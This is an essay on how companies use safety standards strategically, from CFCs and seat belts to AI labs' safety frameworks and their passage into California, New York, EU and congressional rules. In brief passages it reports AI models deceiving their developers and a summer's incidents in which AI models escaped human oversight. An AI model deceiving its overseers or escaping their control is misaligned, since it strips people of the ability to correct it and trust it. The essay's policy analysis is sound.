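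Companies seem to both delay and promote stricter standards. Some analysts claim that American car makers delayed emission standards in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their research. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. An executive at Maytag, a competitor, complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon.

Puller worked through a numerical example with one firm and then with two equal firms. The regulator sets a standard, which is the share of the harm from each unit of output that firms must eliminate. Puller compared a regulator that can commit to its first standard with one that can't.

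| | Standard | Innovation by each firm | Share of the possible gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, regulator commits | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, regulator can't commit | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator commits | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator can't commit | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist facing a regulator that can't commit does no research, because it has no rivals to burden and a discovery would only bring a stricter standard. With two firms, neither can safely skip research, because the other could innovate and raise its rival's costs. In this example, rivalry offsets most of the ratchet effect, so each firm innovates only slightly less than it would if the regulator could commit.

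The results change when one firm can comply more cheaply than the other. If the gap is modest, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, so the low-cost firm has almost no reason to innovate more. If the gap is large, the regulator sets a very strict standard even though it drives out the high-cost firm, and the low-cost firm innovates heavily to bring about that standard. If the gap is larger still, the regulator gives up on regulating. In 1998, American energy officials had a similar worry that requiring refrigerators to be as efficient as the best maker's might raise antitrust concerns.

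Puller also modeled firms that can copy part of a competitor's technology, which is the closest his model comes to publishing. Each firm's innovation falls from 0.08 with no copying to 0.04 when its competitor can copy 40% of its technology, and to zero when the competitor can copy 80% or more. A firm that expects to give everything away therefore has no strategic reason to develop the method.

This counts against the strategic explanation of publishing, though less than it first appears. In Puller's model, the regulator sees every innovation whether or not competitors can copy it, so publication can't make a standard more likely. In practice, a lab may have to publish a method before regulators notice it. The lab could instead show the method to officials privately, but a regulator that wants other firms to adopt it will eventually have to tell them what to do.

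The effect also depends on the form of regulation. If the regulator taxes pollution instead of setting a standard, it lowers the tax when technology gets cheaper, which reduces rivals' costs. Puller doesn't claim that his numbers apply to real industries, because they are sensitive to the equations he chose, and he left testing to later research.

### What stays expensive after publication

Even when a method is free, as Petri is, a rival has to pay for the staff and computing power to use it. The rival may also lack know-how that was never published. A lab that has used a test for two years knows which warnings are usually false alarms and which fixes make the product worse. Its competitors may have to learn this by trial and error, or hire people who already know it.

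A standard costs least for the firm whose products already fit it. In the 1980s, Puller recounts, General Motors and Ford generally opposed a fuel-economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, while Chrysler, which had dropped many of its large cars, favoured a higher one. Similarly, a lab that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this when other people run the model on their own machines, even if a published paper explains the monitoring method well.

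The effect on the leader also depends on which of the rival's costs publication removes. Research is a fixed cost, so if publication only saves the rival some research, the standard still adds 10 to the rival's unit cost and the leader still gains 111. Publishing would then cost the leader nothing, unless the research bill would have driven the rival out of the market. A strategic leader would therefore prefer to publish methods that are easy to learn but expensive for others to run, rather than a cheap filter that anyone can install.

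A firm could also license its method for a fee instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. In the two-firm example, the leader's method saves the rival 4 per unit, so the leader could charge up to 4 per unit. At that fee, the rival's unit cost rises by 10, as it does under secrecy, and the leader also collects about 83 in fees, for a total gain of 193. Licensing would beat publishing if the chance of a standard were above about 11%, compared with 60% for a free method.

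Unocal, an American oil company, earned fees of this kind from a petrol standard. Puller describes how it applied for a patent on cleaner-burning petrol in December 1990 and, in June 1991, showed California's air regulator research suggesting that changes to petrol could cut emissions cheaply. In November 1991, the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent. Unocal announced its patent and its plan to collect royalties in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Courts allowed it to charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Unocal of hiding its intentions so that the regulator would adopt the standard.

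Unocal's profit depended partly on the regulator not knowing about the fee. An AI regulator that knew a method carried a fee might choose another or write a rule that didn't require a particular method. Much safety work is also hard to license. Competitors can adopt the ideas in a risk policy, for example, because copyright protects only its wording.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that industry once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, resisted limits for years before supporting international limits in 1986. The following year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required CFC production to fall by half. In March 1988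 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's commercial interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, partly because an American ban on their use in spray cans had left producers with too much capacity. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and require hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so fewer companies could compete. But customers wouldn't pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

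Small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers. Governments promised to help developing countries get the new technology, but they protected the large producers by rejecting compulsory licensing. Puller quotes the head of the United Nations Environment Programme as saying that the difficulties in the negotiations were "all who was going to gain an edge over who".

Ted Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, disputes an important part of this story in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011): the common belief that substitutes were ready before the treaty. DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop. The company stopped its research soon afterwards, when the threat of regulation receded. In 1986 DuPont and other American firms accepted something like a freeze on emissions, but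 they protested loudly when negotiators moved towards a 50% cut. By Parson's account, the important technical advances came after the treaty and because of it.

Parson traces the rumour of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 journal article based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. He doesn't name the article, but his description fits one that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. Maxwell and Briscoe's later paper, however, describes DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited and mentions a breakthrough only as something European producers suspected.

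A reply in *Lost in ozone again* (2011) calls Parson's claims "way overstated". It points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, gives the same history and concludes that the economic opportunity made it easier for DuPont to support regulation.

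Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the rumour by comparing how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes with counts for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. There were few mentions of the substitutes before 1987. The treaty then led to an increase of about 400% in patents, or 135% by a more conservative method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed the treaty. They rose gradually instead, and the increase was statistically significant only from 1989.

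This is good evidence against a hidden breakthrough, but a company can raise rivals' costs without one. DuPont only had to expect that it could develop substitutes more cheaply than its competitors, and Parson's chronology is consistent with that. It is less consistent with the idea that DuPont wanted a strict treaty from the start.

DuPont's executives said they were following the science. One told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week the company decided to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had already chosen its direction in 1986. By 1991 it was urging American officials to speed up the phase-out. The record is consistent with DuPont accepting limits under pressure and later seeing a profit in stricter ones.

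DuPont also showed that a standard was feasible without giving away its technology. When it announced that it would stop making CFCs, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency called the news an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. This gave regulators the reassurance they needed, but competitors still had to develop the chemicals themselves.

Even so, DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms, which had bought its most profitable remaining CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell. Falkner (2005) likewise stresses that industrial users of CFCs, as well as producers, shaped the phase-out after 1987.

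### Volvo and the seat belt

Volvo is the more familiar example of a company giving away a safety invention. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed a seat belt that crossed the chest and hips and that people could fasten with one hand. By Volvo's own account, it introduced the belt in 1959 and immediately let every car maker use the patent. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place that decision around 1963, when all new Volvos had front belts. A delay until then would have given Volvo a few years' head start.

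Volvo says it wanted a better belt because a relative of its president, Gunnar Engellau, had died in a crash, partly due to the faults of an older type. This is a reason to develop the belt, but only indirectly a reason to give it away. A widely shared post quotes Volvo as saying that the belt had more value as a free life-saving tool than as a source of profit, but the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found that the post gave no source.

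Volvo also had a commercial reason to share the design. Priceonomics notes that giving it away suited Volvo's brand, and that keeping it to itself might have damaged the company's reputation for safety. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* adds that the open patent helped establish Volvo as a leader in safety. Neither account shows what Volvo's managers were thinking at the time, so they may not have planned the benefit to the brand.

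Volvo may have given up less than the story suggests. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office was unsure whether to grant a patent, according to its *Life-saving invention*, because another three-point belt already existed. If competitors could have used a different design, Volvo couldn't have charged much for its own.

Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, claims much of the credit for Volvo's belt. It developed a diagonal belt in the 1950s to protect its employees, after car makers had shown little interest because they feared belts would make driving seem dangerous. It says Volvo based its belt on this research. Andreasson and Baeckstroem (2000) also credit Vattenfall in *The Seat Belt*, a history the company published, and say it left further development to industry in 1959. Another company made Vattenfall's earlier belt under licence, according to *Did you know that...*, a note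 by the seat-belt manufacturer Autoliv. That belt was the standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s, so a licensed design can spread too.

Volvo was like the leader in the two-firm example, already taking the precaution when others were not. Belts are cheap to copy, so a rule requiring them would have cost its competitors about as much per car as belts cost Volvo. In the example, if both firms pay 2, the leader's profit rises from 642 to 676, which is still below the 711 it would earn if neither firm took the precaution. Volvo therefore had a reason to want a rule but was unlikely to profit from its competitors' costs. A rule could also have hurt Volvo, because its reputation depended on being safer than other car makers.

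The free patent didn't quickly produce a common standard. Belts spread fast in Sweden, where more than three-quarters of new cars had them by 1961, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Britain didn't require front belts in new cars until 1965, as *Paternalism in Historical Context* recounts, and Germany didn't until 1974. AAA, the American motoring organisation, notes that the first federal rule in the United States, in 1968, didn't specify a design, so many manufacturers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts even though Volvo's design was free. Few people used the separate belts. Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the modern seat belt* dates the American requirement for combined three-point belts in front seats to 1973, 14 years after Volvo introduced its own.

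## How published safety policies entered law

Frontier safety frameworks became compulsory much faster than Volvo's seat belt did. California required them by law a little over two years after a company first published one on its website. The resulting laws and codes mostly combine a published framework, tests for dangerous capabilities and reports of safety incidents. The framework came largely from the labs, incident reporting came mostly from older kinds of regulation, and the tests have mixed origins.

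### From one lab to sixteen companies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting on its own. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. It also promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. The general approach came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now named METR, which published its own account of it the same month.

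The British government took up the idea within weeks of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a list of good practices that included "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore had both the government's request and Anthropic's example when they wrote their own frameworks.

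OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued as a "beta" in December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" and described planned tests to give warning before a model reached one, but it was less firm than Anthropic's policy about what the company would do next.

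Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model and explain how the company would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

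The two governments carried over the framework, the thresholds and the promise to hold back, but they let each company choose its own thresholds. They added no duty to report incidents, and nobody could enforce the promises. The commitments did lead more companies to publish policies. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, including Meta and xAI, which had none before Seoul. The strategic explanation predicts this order of events. However, the commitments probably added little to rivals' costs, because a company that chooses its own thresholds can write a policy cheaply.

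### Europe's code

The European Union was already drafting AI law when Anthropic published its policy. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents within 15 days. The final Act, which negotiators settled in December 2023, extended incident reporting to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act doesn't mention a safety framework, but developers of these models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce any "systemic risks" and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

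The framework entered EU law through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including the labs. Its safety chapter has each company write a "safety and security framework" that defines levels of risk and states in advance which levels the company will accept, much as the labs' own policies do.

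The code goes further than those policies in several ways. Companies must send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and they must normally let independent evaluators test the model. They must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a category close to harmful manipulation, from its framework three months earlier. But the code is weaker than lab practice on public disclosure, because it requires companies to publish at most a summary of the framework.

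Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act also binds developers that don't sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Google signed, though Google warned that the Act and the code might slow Europe's AI development. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

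### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went well beyond what AI labs were already doing. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the backing of campaign groups. The bill would have required a written safety protocol and a means of shutting a model down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and an adverse-event reporting system like those in other industries.

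Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around that report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards and protects its models from theft. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model. The larger developers' reports resemble system cards because they must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk.

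Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company argued that the bill would formalise what it and other labs already did, and that without such a law labs might face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The argument is consistent with either motive, profit or safety. OpenAI instead urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

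New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, agreed to amendments that replaced most of it with California's text. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Bores.

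Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation now counts three states with framework laws.

| | Published framework | Capability tests | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab policies, 2023–24 | Lab writes it and can change it | Lab chooses tests and thresholds | No general duty to tell officials |
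| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies promise to publish one | Companies promise to set thresholds and assess risks against them | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Full text to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public | Four named risks, normally with outside evaluators | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large developers must publish it and comply with it | Framework describes the tests, and model reports summarise the results | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
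| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | Within 72 hours |

### What the state laws require

The state laws follow the labs most closely on frameworks and tests. Neither California nor New York sets a required test for models or a maximum level of risk. A large developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework, fails to follow the one it has or makes misleading statements about its risks. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones.

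An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The complaint depended on OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied, as Fortune reported, that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

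The laws go further than the labs did on reporting incidents. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about several kinds of event, including some in which nobody is hurt. One is when a model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

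California's definition of a catastrophe is also broader. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and OpenAI's 2025 framework uses similar figures to define severe harm. SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A lab that copied its old policy into a legal document would have left out some of the risks the law covers.

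### What the labs have relaxed

While legislators made frameworks compulsory, the labs loosened some of the promises in theirs. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

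The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Time reported that Anthropic instead promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors kept going.

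Anthropic's earlier policies also had exceptions that depended on what others did. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it would publicly admit the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

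OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

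SB 53 does little to stop such changes. A large developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need approval. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it could drop the promise to pause without changing the compliance framework. A clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival behaves recklessly also seems compatible with SB 53, since a lab that invokes it is still following its framework. The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks whatever their competitors do.

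The exceptions weaken the first step of the strategic explanation. A lab that hopes its example will force others to follow should want to look committed, and a clause that permits retreat makes the example less convincing. The exceptions do fit a lab that worries about being at a disadvantage if its rivals are less cautious, either because it wants to protect its profits or because it thinks a careful lab that falls behind can do little good.

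### The framework reaches Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft ran to 269 pages (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026) and placed duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026), the same threshold as in California. Its main addition was mandatory outside assessment. According to questions and answers from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), every large developer would have to hire independent verification organisations to assess whether its framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These organisations would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce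 Department body that tests frontier models.

Critics objected mainly to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July the two sponsors replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It cut the time for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, matching New York's deadline, according to the online post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of its four definitions of a critical incident required no actual harm. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying such an order carried a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill still barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic frontier risks.

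Anthropic then offered lawmakers its own draft bill. The leaked draft, which the company confirmed, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Politico observed that the language mirrors California's laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). California used those figures to decide which risks a lab must describe, but Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may block a model.

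The draft disappointed many of Anthropic's usual allies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The department could never set a standard for what counts as safe, and the law would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

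Audits this easy to pass would hardly raise rivals' costs, so the draft looks more like the attempt to get lenient rules that Delaney and colleagues thought possible. One national law would also spare Anthropic and its rivals the expense of following several state laws.

Members of Congress had announced three stronger proposals by early December, but none had become law. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, the same day Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of their SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state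 laws.

The FRONTIER Act is closest to what labs do now. It contains no binding federal safety standards, and independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. Labs already invite outsiders to test some models, but they choose the testers and decide what to do about the results. Under this bill, they would no longer make the final decision on whether to release a model that the government considered dangerous.

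The MONITOR Act would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model. No published framework gives an outsider the power to approve releases, but the practical change would be smaller than this suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

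Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the labs released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a lab's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks and incident reports among the bill's requirements, so the bill keeps the elements that came through the state laws. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

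### How far publishing caused the laws

The evidence that companies' published policies shaped the law is strongest for the framework requirement. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Legislatures rarely state the source of an idea this plainly. The European code also supports this explanation, because its drafters added a framework requirement that was not in the Act.

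The other elements have earlier or separate origins. Europe proposed incident reports for AI in 2021. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies promised the White House to have experts test their models before release. The 10^26 threshold came from an executive order. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. So even the MONITOR Act's approach has a precedent in a lab's lobbying, though not in that lab's published safety policy.

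Ideas also spread through the people who proposed them. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licensing. Markus Anderljung of GovAI wrote the paper with a large group of co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and later helped to lead one of the groups that drafted the European code. Because the same few hundred specialists advise labs, governments and campaign groups, it is hard to separate the influence of a published policy from that of the people who helped to write it.

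Legislators would probably have passed something without the labs' frameworks. Wiener introduced SB 1047 when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one, and campaigners kept pressing for a law after the veto. The frameworks seem to have changed the content of the laws. In both California and New York, a bill with stronger duties gave way to one that required little more than the leading labs already did. The existing frameworks made that compromise easy to write and for the labs to accept. They may not have been the reason for it, since Newsom objected to other features of SB 1047 in his veto message, including its focus on the size and cost of models.

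By late 2026, events had become a stronger influence. In September, ARI (2026), Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to the Senate, citing that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight, and asking that the government, rather than the companies, set safety standards. Jacobs likewise complained about companies that "write their own rules". Yet voluntary proposals still give legislators ideas for laws. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and singled out the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. He wanted a law requiring all AI companies to have such monitors.

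## How standards bodies, customers, insurers and courts adopt published practice

A published safety method can become hard to avoid even without legislation. A standards body may write it into a technical standard, customers may ask for it in their contracts, an insurer may refuse to cover a company that doesn't use it, and a court may find a company negligent for leaving it out. A competitor can stay away from standards bodies, customers and insurers that insist on the method, but it can't avoid the courts as easily.

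### Who writes technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards organisations, such as Britain's BSI, which send experts to write its standards. Many of the experts work for technology companies, which can afford to lend staff to unpaid committee work.

A standard begins when a member proposes it, usually with an outline or a first draft. A working group revises the text, and the national members then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

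Whoever writes the first draft of a standard has a lot of influence over the final version, because the draft sets the scope and definitions, and anyone who wants something different has to argue for a change. A company that has already published a method can offer wording that works in practice, while objectors have to come up with an alternative.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to speed up the development of standards. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it revises after public comment and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The first topics included documenting and testing AI models. If NIST includes a lab's method in a draft, the lab gets its wording in front of a committee without having to propose a standard itself.

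The joint committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, keep records and review its own performance. It doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities a lab must test for or how safe a model must be, so it draws little on the labs' frameworks. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

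In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. These have more legal weight than most standards because, once the European Commission accepts one and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. But the standards the Commission requested mainly cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies.

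The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, soon after making voluntary safety commitments to the White House, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members compare their practices and publish reports on subjects such as capability tests and risk thresholds, which lets them agree on a method before any formal committee discusses it. The Forum doesn't certify anyone and has no power over outsiders.

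CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers and also writes guidance. Its name may have changed. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump told agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two weeks later, CAISI's British counterpart referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

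The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes unusually openly how lab practice could become a formal standard. The institute wants to work out best practice with developers rather than impose requirements, and it hopes the results will later inform technical standards. Labs that take part would therefore help write the practice that others may have to follow, though so far this is only a plan.

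The best example of a lab's published text becoming an industry standard is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools that has little to do with safety. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. They had good reason to, because it made their own products more useful. A test for dangerous capabilities offers a competitor no such benefit, and no ISO or European standard appears to have adopted a frontier lab's test or framework.

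### The labs' own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested one at a G7 meeting in June 2026. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he wanted the United States to lead it in close cooperation with other democracies. In July he proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

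Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that its members fund. It writes rules for American brokers, examines them, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

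Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

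Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a new AI safety body without the government. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, the authority would have four main jobs: supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certifying auditors, and spelling out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The last would be the most direct route yet from a lab's published promises to a common standard.

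The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, and it was unclear how the two bodies would divide the work.

It was also unclear who would have to take part, and the group had not settled the rules for membership. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The planners didn't expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models, though the authority's standards could cover these companies later if their models became capable enough.

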